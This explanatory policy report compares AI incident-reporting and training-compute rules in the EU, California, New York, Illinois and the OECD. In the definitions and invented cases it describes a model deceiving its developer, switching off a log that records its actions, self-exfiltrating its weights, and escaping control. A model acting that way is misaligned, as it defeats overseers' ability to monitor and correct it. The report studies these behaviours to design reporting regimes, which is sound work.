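# Incident and training-compute reporting by AI developers: what is reported, in what format, and how reports stay comparable

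## Who reports what, to whom, and why

Governments use incident reports and training-compute reports to keep track of the companies that build the most capable AI models. In an incident report, a company tells an authority that one of its models has caused harm or, under some definitions, nearly did. A training-compute report states how much computation was used to train a model. As of early December 2026, the European Union, China and California require incident reports, and New York and Illinois will do so from 1 January 2027. Of these five, only the EU also requires developers to report training compute. The three US states use compute to determine which developers their laws cover, but don't require them to report the figure.

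### Models, training and FLOP

The AI models covered here each consist of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Training sets the weights. The program makes a prediction about a piece of data, measures the error, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it, and repeats this across a huge amount of text, images or code. Developers then usually train the model further by fine-tuning it on selected examples and by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the weights are adjusted to favour whatever scored well.

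The unit of training compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one arithmetic step such as multiplying two numbers. Training compute is the total number of these operations. Chip makers use almost the same abbreviation for operations per second. A chip that performs 10^15 operations per second would take more than 3,000 years to reach 10^26 operations. Ten thousand such chips running at full speed would take about 116 days.

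American states have built laws around the figure of 10^26 training operations. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a foundation model as one with broad training data, general output and a wide range of possible tasks. A frontier developer is a company that has trained a frontier model or begun to train one. It becomes a "large" frontier developer, with extra duties, once it and its affiliates have annual revenue above $500 million. The EU AI Act calls its top category the general-purpose AI model with systemic risk, and presumes that a model belongs there above 10^25 FLOP. That is a tenth of the American figure, so a model can fall under the European rules but not the Californian ones.

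### Why incidents, and why compute

Incident reporting is meant to catch failures that testing misses. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reviews reporting systems in nine safety-critical American industries, from nuclear power to pesticides. It points out that audits before release may miss problems, that some capabilities appear unexpectedly after release, and that a general-purpose model can fail in any setting where people use it. It also cites normal accident theory, which holds that complex systems will eventually produce severe accidents. Even if severe accidents are not inevitable, each company learns only from its own failures unless somebody collects reports from all of them.

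Some evidence suggests that compulsory reporting also changes behaviour. Wei and Heim cite work by Kesari showing that identity theft complaints fell by an average of 10.1% where firms had to report data breaches to the state's attorney general, perhaps because firms became more careful. Catastrophic AI incidents, unlike identity theft, are so far too rare for anyone to test an AI law in the same way.

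Training compute lets a legislature attach duties to a model that does not yet exist, because a developer has to secure chips before a training run and so knows roughly how much compute the run will use. California's SB 53 does this by defining frontier developers to include companies that have started a run and intend to pass the compute threshold. The law also requires the state's Department of Technology to review its definitions every year, considering, among other criteria, whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them and whether outsiders can verify this. Compute meets the first of these criteria well, but it meets the second poorly as long as developers don't have to file the figure.

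Compute is also only a proxy for risk. The California legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may eventually pose catastrophic risks as well.

### Sharing, reporting and responding

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes three activities that discussions of AI incidents often conflate. Information sharing is the ongoing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers and governments. It needs no triggering event and depends on trust. Incident reporting goes one way, from a company to an authority, after an event that meets a set definition, and is usually required by law. Incident response is the real-time work of containing the damage and recovering from it, done mostly by the developer's own staff.

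Suppose someone steals a model's weights. The company responds by shutting the thief out of its systems. If the theft meets the legal definition of an incident, the company reports it by notifying the state. It shares information by telling rival companies how the thief got in.

The Forum rightly warns against assuming that a law requiring companies to file reports also gives the receiving agency the staff to act on them. It also warns that companies will withhold information from a voluntary exchange if taking part can trigger a legal duty to report.

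The Forum's advice to leave most near misses to voluntary sharing is easier to dispute. It argues that broad mandatory triggers would make serious signals harder to spot. But the Forum is an industry body, and its members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) include companies that the reporting laws are meant to bind. As of May 2026, the sharing agreement they signed in March 2025 had operated only among themselves, and they were still exploring sharing with government partners. A near miss reported through that channel could inform the five other members without reaching any public authority. Wei and Heim are more open to mandatory near-miss reporting, provided that reporting carries no punishment. They cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm, so most of the incidents available to learn from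 fall below the threshold at which mandatory reporting normally begins.

### The purpose of a scheme decides its fields

Wei and Heim describe any reporting scheme along seven dimensions:

- the policy goal, which is either learning about safety or accountability for harm;
- who submits reports and who receives them;
- the type of incident: safety, rights or security;
- how far the risk has materialised, from a latent hazard through a near miss to actual harm;
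- whether reporting is voluntary or mandatory;
- whether the reporter is named, known only in confidence, or anonymous;
- what the recipient does next, such as sharing the information, auditing the company or taking regulatory action.

The goal of a reporting scheme shapes its design more than any other choice. Schemes that pursue both learning and accountability are rare because the two goals require opposite design choices. For example, a pilot who fears a fine will not volunteer a mistake. Emergency response is another goal, with its own requirements. Wei and Heim do not list it, but they come close when they suggest a phased mandate, in which a company sends a short notice soon after discovering an incident, so that officials can judge whether to step in, and supplies the details later.

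One case they mention is an AI system that accidentally deleted all of a company's code. A report meant for learning would cover what the user had asked for, what permissions the system had, which safeguard failed and what nearly stopped the deletion. The company's name adds little, and leaving it out may make the report more candid. A report meant for accountability needs the name, the size of the loss, the legal definition that the event meets, and when the company learned of it. Emergency responders first need to know whether the system is still running, who else is exposed and whom to call, and nearly everything else can wait.

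Aviation has the best-known learning scheme. NASA, which does not regulate airlines, runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the US Federal Aviation Administration. NASA removes identities from the reports, and with some exceptions the regulator cannot use them for enforcement. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975. NASA also runs a copy of the system for American railways, but only 23 of 800 companies joined. Wei and Heim doubt that the aviation model would work for AI, where developers compete hard, guard technical details and have almost no labour unions to act as partners. The railway result supports their doubt, because it shows that companies may not take part even when a neutral body runs the system.

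The American state laws are closer to notification and accountability. All three require the state to set up a channel for reports with the same four items: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. There is no separate item for causes. In California, reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), while the attorney general enforces the act. This separation slightly resembles the one between NASA and the aviation regulator, but it is much weaker because nothing in the act bars the attorney general from using an incident report against the company that filed it.

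Wei and Heim report a European Commission poll in which 81% of consumers with a product problem had told the retailer or service provider, 26% the manufacturer and 10% a government agency. The state laws require reports from the developer, which corresponds to the manufacturer in that poll. A business that builds a product on someone else's model may hear of harm well before the developer does, but it has no duty to report under these laws. Members of the public may use the same reporting channels as developers.

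### The duties as of December 2026

The federal government required reporting before any state did. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required companies to tell the federal government about their training of models above 10^26 operations, the protection of the weights and the results of safety tests. It also required operators of very large computing clusters to disclose the clusters' locations and computing power. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, but McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that the Illinois threshold mirrors the one in the order.

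When Wei and Heim surveyed the field in July 2025, only China and the EU had adopted incident-reporting mandates for general-purpose AI. California's governor signed SB 53 that September. New York followed with the RAISE Act, whose final definitions and duties appear in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as sharing one core template, and the texts support this, often matching word for word.

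| Law | Who reports | What | To whom | Since when | Role of training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 52 | Providers whose model meets the systemic-risk condition | Notification, with information showing that the model meets it | European Commission | 2 August 2025 | Trigger; the notification has to support the figure |
| EU AI Act, Article 53 | Providers of general-purpose models, with an exemption for some open-source ones | Technical documentation, on request | The Commission's AI Office and national authorities | 2 August 2025; for models already on the market, 2 August 2027 | **Figure required** |
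| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of models with systemic risk | Serious incidents and corrective measures | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 August 2025 | Trigger only |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers; large ones for the summaries | Critical safety incidents; summaries of internal-use risk assessments | Cal OES | 1 January 2026 | Trigger only |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers; large ones for the summaries and the disclosure statement | Critical safety incidents; internal-use summaries; disclosure statement | DIGIT, an office in the Department of Financial Services | 1 January 2027 | Trigger only |
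| Illinois, SB 315 | Frontier developers; large ones for the summaries and the disclosure statement | Critical safety incidents; internal-use summaries; disclosure statement | State emergency management agency; incidents also to the attorney general | 1 January 2027 | Trigger only |
| US federal law | Nobody, under any general duty | – | – | Order 14110 lapsed in January 2025; FRONTIER Act pending | The bill uses 10^26 as a trigger |
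| China, generative AI regulation | Providers of generative AI services | Illegal content | Government | August 2023 | None |

The European entries follow the Act as adopted in 2024, which also allowed the Commission to fine model providers from 2 August 2026. An annex to Article 53 requires the documentation to include the computational resources used in training. The duty that Wei and Heim discuss is a separate one, in Article 73, for high-risk AI systems such as hiring software, and those reports go to national authorities. The Chinese entry follows Wei and Heim's description from July 2025. China's regulation also requires providers to give users a channel for reporting problems.

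The recipients listed for Illinois, and the split between large and other developers, come from the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* as engrossed, meaning as the first chamber passed it. The final act may differ in detail. The engrossed bill postpones two further duties, a published safety framework and a yearly independent audit, until 2028.

The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that New York has opened its filing portal and directs large developers to register by 1 January. The disclosure statement they file covers names, addresses, owners and contact persons, but it does not include a compute figure. The office could add one without a new law, because the act allows it to set the contents of the statement and to consider further reporting requirements by rule.

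For now, a company in any of the three states determines for itself whether it has crossed 10^26. The same National Law Review guide sensibly advises developers to write a memorandum that records their computing assumptions. The number will stay in the company's own files, where an authority will see it only if it has some reason to look for it.

All three states let a developer meet the incident-reporting duty by following a federal standard that the state has designated as equivalent or stricter, though New York would still require copies of the reports, and the Illinois bill would accept only a standard that includes independent audits. Congress has not yet passed such a standard. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would originally have barred states from imposing new incident-reporting obligations on AI developers. Broadband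 Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 19 November Trahan released an outline under which more protective state laws would survive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that the new version would also widen incident reporting, and that Obernolte has not agreed to the changes. The full text is not public, so the bill's eventual reporting duties are still unknown.

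### SB 53's summaries of internal use

Most of what SB 53 requires companies to publish about a particular model depends on deployment, which the act defines as making a model available to a third party. Companies also use frontier models internally, sometimes before any customer sees them. The act separately requires a large frontier developer to send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies in writing. Developers submit these summaries through the same online portal as incident reports. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* opens that portal to both developers and the public.

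Summaries of internal-use risk assessments are the only regular filings in the Californian scheme that can cover a model nobody outside the company has used, and they are due even if nothing has gone wrong. One of the risks they cover is that a model gets around the company's own oversight. The weakness is that the requirement applies to "any" assessment. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish and follow a framework describing how it assesses internal-use risk, but the act sets no minimum number of assessments and no required contents for the summary. One company could send two paragraphs and another forty pages, and both might comply.

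Outsiders will learn little from the summaries either way. California's act exempts them from public-records requests and allows only staff with a specific need to know to see them. The anonymised annual report that Cal OES must produce from January 2027 covers critical safety incidents, with no mention of internal-use assessments. New York has tightened the arrangement somewhat. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) requires a developer that wants a different schedule to get the office's agreement, and it allows the office to pass the summaries to other government bodies. California's act expressly allows officials to forward incident reports and whistleblower reports, but doesn't mention forwarding the summaries.

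## What counts as a reportable incident

A developer must report an event only when it meets a legal definition of an incident, and these definitions differ widely. If someone steals a frontier model's weights and no injury follows, the developer must report the theft in the European Union but not in California. Wei and Heim found no consensus on the meaning of "AI incident" as of July 2025, and the laws passed since then have not produced one.

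### The definitions in use

The broadest official definition comes from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that develops shared policy standards. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, define an AI incident as an "event, circumstance or series of events" in which the development, use or malfunction of AI systems leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four harms:

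- injury or harm to the health of a person or group;
- disruption of the management and operation of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

Harm to health includes psychological harm, and harm to property includes an organisation's financial losses. Training a model on proprietary data can be an incident even before anyone uses the model, because it may infringe copyright.

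An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to one of these harms. Perset and Aranda place two categories above the ordinary incident. A serious incident involves death or serious harm, and an AI disaster disrupts a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope. A serious hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to either. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) uses these five levels as the answer options for severity. The OECD lets each jurisdiction set the threshold for "serious".

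The AI Incident Database is a public catalogue that editors compile from press articles, court filings and other open documents. No law depends on its definition of an incident, but researchers draw on its records. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment" that implicates an AI system. Because the harm need only be alleged, the editors don't have to judge every factual claim. They file hazards that have not yet led to an event separately, as "issues". The database's example is research showing that slightly altered street signs can fool machine-learning software, which was an issue because nobody had yet exploited the weakness.

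In the EU AI Act as adopted in 2024, a serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four outcomes. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, quote the list from Article 3(49):

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure;
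- infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The OECD based its definition of a serious incident on a draft of the EU's list, but the definition also covers communities, labour rights and intellectual property. The third item on the EU's list has no threshold of seriousness, so read literally, it makes a minor breach of a rights obligation reportable even though a moderate injury is not.

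The definition in Article 3(49) covers AI systems, meaning finished products, whereas the duty on frontier developers concerns models. In July 2025 the Commission's AI Office interpreted that duty to cover a general-purpose model's malfunction if it leads to any of the four outcomes. The AI Office also counts serious cybersecurity breaches of the model or its physical infrastructure, including cyberattacks, theft of the weights, and self-exfiltration, in which a model copies its own weights out of the developer's control. It counts these breaches even without injury or loss, reasoning that they bear on the developer's separate duties to manage systemic risk and keep the model secure. The Act's definition doesn't mention such breaches, so a court could take a narrower view.

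The State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) has a list of its own. A critical safety incident is any of four events:

1. someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, modifies them or exfiltrates them, and death or bodily injury results;
2. harm results from the materialisation of a catastrophic risk;
3. loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury;
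4. a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evade the control of its developer or user; or, without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. The act does not make clear whether an incident of this kind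 that falls below the threshold, with 20 deaths for example, still counts as a catastrophic risk materialising.

New York's RAISE Act adopts California's definition, according to Sidhu and colleagues. An earlier version set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

### Four choices inside each definition

Each definition of a reportable incident specifies whether harm must have occurred, how severe it must be, how directly the AI must have caused it, and whether events during the developer's own tests count.

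The OECD and the text of the EU AI Act use "incident" only for events that have caused harm. The AI Incident Database also accepts events that nearly caused harm. California also counts deception of the developer, and the EU's AI Office counts security breaches, even if no one is harmed.

Definitions differ more on how severe the harm must be. Atherton and McGregor count an unjustified account suspension or a corrected court filing, but not ordinary inconvenience. The EU requires serious harm in most categories. DLA Piper (2025) reports broad industry criticism of vague and undefined terms in the EU definition. The Commission has tried to clarify some of these terms in draft guidance for high-risk systems. California's threshold depends on the cause. One bodily injury is enough if it results from a theft of weights or a loss of control, while other harm has to come from a catastrophic risk.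 *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that meets neither condition, a cyber breach that affects 10,000 users and causes documented psychological harm. The paper points to DORA, the EU's digital resilience law for financial firms, as a middle way. DORA uses measurable thresholds such as 100,000 affected clients, 24 hours of disruption or €100,000 in losses.

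The OECD and the EU count harm that an AI system led to "directly or indirectly". Perset and colleagues treat the link as direct when a self-driving car misreads a signal and crashes, or when a fraud detector fails to flag suspicious transactions. They treat it as indirect when a physician accepts a diagnostic tool's wrong suggestion, or when someone deliberately uses a working system to cause harm. Editors at the AI Incident Database ask whether the same harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. California's definition of catastrophic risk requires the AI to contribute materially to the harm, and it excludes risks from information that people could already find elsewhere in substantially similar form.

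Harm during a test can be an incident under the OECD's definition, which covers development as well as use. Atherton and McGregor presume that errors confined to testing are not incidents, though a test that causes real harm can still qualify. California exempts deception only in an evaluation designed to elicit it, so the exemption does not apply if a model evades its developer's monitoring during a routine test of coding skill. This distinction is sensible because unprovoked deception is evidence that a model tends to deceive, not just that it can when an evaluation is built to provoke it.

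### Five cases

These invented cases show how the choices combine:

1. A thief copies a frontier model's weights. No injury follows.
2. During ordinary internal work, a model deceives its developer by switching off a log that would have recorded its actions. No harm follows.
3. The same model does the same thing in an evaluation designed to provoke deception.
4. A chatbot gives thousands of users the same wrong advice about a painkiller dose. Several hundred are ill for a day, and nobody needs a hospital.
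5. Because of one fault, an AI agent deletes a different small customer's files every day for a month. Each customer loses a few thousand dollars.

| Case | OECD incident | AI Incident Database | EU, Article 3(49) as written | EU, AI Office's reading | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Stolen weights | No; a hazard | No, unless AI helped cause the theft | Doubtful | **Yes** | No |
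| 2. Deception outside a test | No; a hazard | Usually an issue | No | Only if it is a serious security breach | **Yes**, if it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk |
| 3. Deception inside a test | No; a hazard at most | No | No | No | No |
| 4. Harmful answer to thousands | **Yes** | **Yes** | Doubtful | Doubtful | No |
| 5. Same fault for a month | **Yes** | **Yes**, in one record or several | Doubtful | Doubtful | No |

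The entries apply the wording of each text, and a regulator could read the doubtful ones either way.

California's treatment of stolen weights is hard to defend. The developer doesn't have to report a theft until it leads to death or injury, and by then the thief may have had the model for months. The weights may well be worth more than $1 billion, and the act counts intangible property, but the property threshold applies only when the model itself does one of the three listed things. The AI Incident Database omits such a theft because the AI was stolen and did not help cause the harm.

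Only the definition that California and New York share clearly covers the deceptive model. But the developer has to judge whether the deception demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk, and two companies could easily reach different conclusions.

For the painkiller advice, California's list of conduct matters more than its numerical thresholds, because even if 60 people had died, the model would not have helped with a weapon, committed anything like a listed crime or escaped anyone's control. In the EU, the outcome depends on whether hundreds of mild illnesses amount to serious harm. Article 3(49) refers to "a person's health", while the OECD's definition of a serious incident also covers the health of "groups of people". Perset and Aranda explicitly allow small incidents to add up to a serious one.

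### Near misses

The usual argument for collecting near misses is that they are more common than harms and have the same causes. For example, a scammer might clone the voice of a victim's relative, only for a bank employee to stop the transfer. The scam worked the same way as one where the money goes through, so investigators can learn the same things from it.

The claim that harmless incidents outnumber harmful ones has some support in medicine, where most of the reported incidents in the hospital study that Wei and Heim cite did no harm. There is little evidence for AI. An early coded sample from the AI Incident Database contains 41 harms, 15 near misses and 44 unclear cases, the reverse of the hospital pattern. But the database depends on public documents, and near misses seldom make the news, so developers' own logs would provide better evidence.

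A stronger argument for requiring reports before harm is confirmed is that nobody may be able to connect the harm to the model. A developer may see its model help someone with a biological weapon, but not what that person does next. The hospital that later treats the victims knows nothing of the conversation. A duty to report only confirmed harm may therefore never take effect. Gomez and colleagues argue for acting before harm is confirmed when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the risk and its result. They cite as precedent the World Health Organization's rule that countries must notify it of even a single case of smallpox.

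They also claim that the fourth part of California's definition is the only current reporting trigger that doesn't require confirmed harm. This is consistent with the wording of Article 3(49), but under the AI Office's reading, a theft of model weights is already reportable by itself. Their claim that no binding AI framework has a general requirement to report near misses is better supported, although aviation, industrial safety and banking all have rules for using near misses.

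The obvious objection is that there could be too many reports. Developers' automated monitors produce a stream of alerts, and Sidhu and colleagues warn that checking them may take more work as the systems grow. The Frontier Model Forum's concern that minor reports would hide serious ones is partly justified. A short list of reportable events, following the smallpox pattern, would address most of it. The list would include stolen weights and assistance with weapons, but not a dangerous request that the model refused.

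Critics can also object that "near miss" is vague. Atherton and McGregor have a workable test, which counts an event as a near harm only if something independent of the system prevented the harm. A worker cutting the power to a dangerous robot meets the test, but a robot detecting its own abnormal movement and shutting down usually doesn't. The test excludes routine successes of safeguards, but it also excludes cases where all but the last safeguard failed, which engineers would want to know about. Some vagueness is tolerable, since legislators kept "serious harm" in their laws even though that term is vague too.

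The objection about the burden on companies is harder to answer. Large developers already run automated monitoring, so much of the extra work would be investigating and writing up events. But automated monitoring is incomplete. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, not monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. A company that looks harder will find more near misses, and may then appear less safe than a careless rival. Aviation deals with this partly by investigating without assigning blame, a protection that California's act does not offer. Together, these arguments support requiring companies to report a few named kinds of near miss much more strongly than they support requiring companies to report every near miss.

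### One event or many

An incident total means little unless the reader knows what was counted. In 2024 the AI Incident Database held over 750 incidents and more than 3,000 reports about them, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). Counting reports instead of incidents would have given a total about four times as high.

The database's editors therefore treat a later article, lawsuit or regulator's notice as another report on the same event. A new event is a "variant" of an old one if it involves the same system and substantially similar causes and harms. A coordinated campaign and a notable event within it can each have a record, so adding up records can count some harm twice. The editors also require harm regardless of scale, so thousands of complaints that a chatbot is offline do not make an incident unless the outage had some consequence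 beyond inconvenience.

The file-deleting agent in case 5 could count as one incident if the unit is the fault, or as 30 if the unit is the deletion. California uses the phrase "a single incident" but gives no rule for combining events. In the EU, act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that a company may group similar incidents in one report if it meets the deadline for the earliest. Grouping reduces paperwork, but losses that are each below the threshold are not added together to reach it. DORA, by contrast, requires financial firms to aggregate related incidents that share a root cause. That rule suits a scheme meant for learning, since fixing the shared cause would end the whole series. But it hides how many people were harmed, so it needs a separate count of victims.

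Some harms are ongoing, with no start or end date. Gomez and colleagues call these standing conditions and cite OpenAI's disclosure that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, roughly 500,000 people, showed risk factors for conditions such as psychosis and mania. If the presence of such users were enough to trigger a report, developers would have to report constantly, but without any trigger the authority would never learn about them. The proposed solution comes from finance, where firms compare fraud losses with a baseline and escalate when the losses exceed a set tolerance. For AI, an abnormal change in the rate, severity or distribution of a harm would trigger a report.

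Developers would first have to agree on what to measure. Anthropic, for example, has looked for "disempowerment potential" in 1.5 million conversations, a category that only partly overlaps with OpenAI's risk factors. Causation is also a problem, because OpenAI's figure covers users at risk without showing how many of them ChatGPT had harmed.

### When an incident should go international

Gomez and colleagues also propose a procedure for deciding which incidents need a response from more than one country. They considered 27 possible dimensions and kept eight criteria, which an assessor applies in order:

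1. **Causation.** Did AI help to cause the event, and how confident is the assessor?
2. **Scope.** Does an existing legal exclusion apply, such as one for military use?
3. **Immediate escalation.** Did a model assist with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did its weights leak, or did the developer lose control of it?
4. **Pattern.** Does the event share a root cause with others in a set period? If so, the assessor treats them as one cluster.
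5. **Harm.** What kind of harm occurred, and did it reach level 4 (severe) or level 5 (catastrophic)?
6. **Spread.** Does containing it require international coordination?
7. **Irreversibility.** Does permanent damage in one country have effects in others?
8. **Near miss.** Did a narrowly averted event reveal a weakness that affects other systems or countries?

The result is "escalate", "alert" or "discard". Meeting the third criterion leads to escalation whether or not harm has followed, and so does severe harm that spreads across borders. An alert means countries should share information or offer support. The theft of weights in case 1 would go straight to escalation.

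The researchers tried the procedure on ten incidents, most of them real and documented. They escalated five, issued alerts for two and discarded three. A cluster of Russian influence operations and a state-sponsored hacking campaign that used Anthropic's Claude Code both passed easily. One discarded case was an alleged ricin plot in which nobody had confirmed that AI played a part. Another concerned a school shooter whose violent conversations OpenAI had allegedly flagged internally without alerting the authorities. That case failed the first criterion because AI had not helped to cause the attack, though it could have helped to detect it.

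The results are less clear for harms that build up from many small events. At the peak, users of the image generator in xAI's Grok were producing about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour. The researchers report that clustering these images brought the case up to the severity threshold, but that neither this case nor the one about psychological harm to chatbot users reached level 4 in any single category of harm on their quantified scale. Both cases still ended in "escalate", so the outcome seems to have depended on the assessors' judgement as well as the written rule. The same team designed and tested the procedure, and it acknowledges that other assessors might decide some cases differently.

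## What an incident report contains and when it is due

The American state laws require four items in an incident report, while the OECD's framework lists 29. The formats differ partly because they serve different readers. Developers also know very little in the first days after an incident, and there is no agreement on how much they should have to report then.

### Four formats

The European Commission published its template for general-purpose models with systemic risk on 4 November 2025. The fields follow Commitment 9 of the EU's Code of Practice, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). Developers sign the Code voluntarily, as a way of showing that they comply with the AI Act. act legal lists nine things that a developer has to report under the commitment, to the best of its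 knowledge:

1. the start and end dates, or the best approximations;
2. the harm, and the victim or affected group;
3. the chain of events that led to the incident;
4. the model involved;
5. the available evidence of the model's involvement;
6. what the developer has done or intends to do in response;
7. what it recommends that the authorities do;
8. a root cause analysis, covering the model's outputs, the inputs behind them and any safeguard that failed or that someone got around;
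9. any connected patterns from the developer's monitoring, such as data on near misses.

The European scheme covers near misses indirectly. Under the ninth item, a developer that reports a serious incident must also disclose any connected near misses that its monitoring detected.

A separate template covers high-risk AI systems, such as hiring software. The Commission released it as a draft in September 2025, together with guidance on Article 73, and took comments until 7 November (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). The template has five sections, beginning with administrative information and data about the system (OlarteMoure, *How to report serious AI incidents*). It is meant to "harmonise the information" that companies send to the authorities (European Commission, *Targeted stakeholder consultation on the Commissions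 guidance on incident reporting*). The draft guidance does not cover general-purpose models (European Commission, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025*, 2025).

Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* expected the final guidance to apply from 2 August 2026, when the EU AI Act's *Article 73* was due to take effect. No final version appears to have come out by early December. The guidance is also less urgent since the Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the package took effect on 27 July and moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Article 73 is in a different chapter from the main requirements for high-risk systems, but it binds only providers of those systems, so it probably has little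 practical effect until the rules defining them apply. Frontier developers report under Article 55, which does not depend on those dates.

Perset and colleagues built the OECD's list from four existing resources: the OECD's scheme for classifying AI systems, two taxonomies used by the AI Incident Database, an international portal of product recalls, and the OECD's own monitor of AI incidents in the news. By the paper's counts, these contain 168 criteria in total, so the team must have merged or dropped many to reach its 88 candidates. It kept ten "recurrent" criteria, which appeared in at least three of the four resources, and added 19 "complementary" ones, about two-thirds of the final list, because it judged them essential.

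The largest cuts were to technical detail. Criteria about training data and the model itself went from 25 to four, while basic particulars such as the title, date and country went from 14 to nine. The shorter list makes sense for a form that anyone should be able to fill in, including a journalist or an injured user, but it is less suitable for a developer that holds the logs. Perset and colleagues accept that people with privileged access may need additional guidelines.

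Only seven of the OECD's 29 criteria are mandatory: a title, a description, the AI system's relation to the incident, information about the submitter, supporting material, severity and type of harm. The date, the system's name and the developer's name are optional, so a complete report could omit when the incident happened and whose model was involved. Countries may make further criteria mandatory, and a regulator of frontier developers should start with the date and the two names.

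Dixon and Frase proposed a fourth format in January 2025 for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. They designed it for a mandatory scheme that would cover near misses as well as harms. Sidhu and colleagues summarise its components as the type of incident, the nature and severity of the harm, technical data, the people and organisations affected, and the context.

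### The fields compared

| Field | Commission, general-purpose models | Commission, high-risk draft | OECD | CSET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | Start and end, or best approximations | Start, end and detection | First known occurrence (optional) | Timeline |
| System | The model involved | EU database number, serial or batch number, software and firmware versions | Name and version (optional) | System cards, model cards and datasheets |
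| Cause | Chain of events first, root cause later | What went wrong and the likely cause first, root cause later | The AI's role; optional boxes for data, model, misuse and interacting systems | Detailed categories from the start |
| Harm | The resulting harm | Main types of harm | Type and severity; amounts optional | Type and severity, plus remediability, optionality and frequency |
| Who was harmed | Victim or affected group | Users | Eight groups, from children to businesses (optional) | Affected people and organisations |

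The CSET and high-risk columns follow Sidhu and colleagues, who attribute the high-risk fields to the Commission's template for general-purpose models. These fields almost certainly come from the high-risk draft instead, because serial numbers and firmware versions suit physical products and the EU database is a register of high-risk systems.

The Commission has not defined "end date". Suppose a developer corrects a chatbot's dangerous dosage advice on 3 March, and the last person to follow that advice falls ill on 9 March. Either date could be the end of the incident. Sidhu and colleagues propose their own template, which defines the end as the day the system returned to normal functioning. An engineer can establish that date easily, but in this example it leaves out the last six days of harm. A better form would have one date for the fix and another for the last known harm.

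The date of detection is easy to overlook, but readers need it to work out how long the fault went unnoticed, which is a rough measure of how well the company monitors its models. They also need it to check whether the report was on time. Commitment 9's list omits it, even though the commitment's deadlines run from when the developer learns that its model was involved.

An incident report that gives only a model's name can't show which weights, safety filters or standing instructions were in place when things went wrong, because the developer may change any of these without changing the name that customers see. A serial number and a firmware version may be enough to identify a piece of hospital equipment, but a general-purpose model runs inside thousands of products at once. Under the monitoring guidelines that Sidhu and colleagues propose, companies would log exact version identifiers and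 configuration settings, and would log and timestamp every change to fine-tuning, safety layers and access to tools.

Deployment context covers where and how people were using the system. The OECD has the most detailed fields for this, including the industry, the business function, how widely the organisation had deployed the system and how much the system could do without human approval. The template by Sidhu and colleagues separates intended use from actual use, so a reader can see whether a general chatbot was giving medical advice. Commitment 9 has no item for context, so developers would have to describe it in the chain of events. They may not know it, because the customer who built the product often has that information instead.

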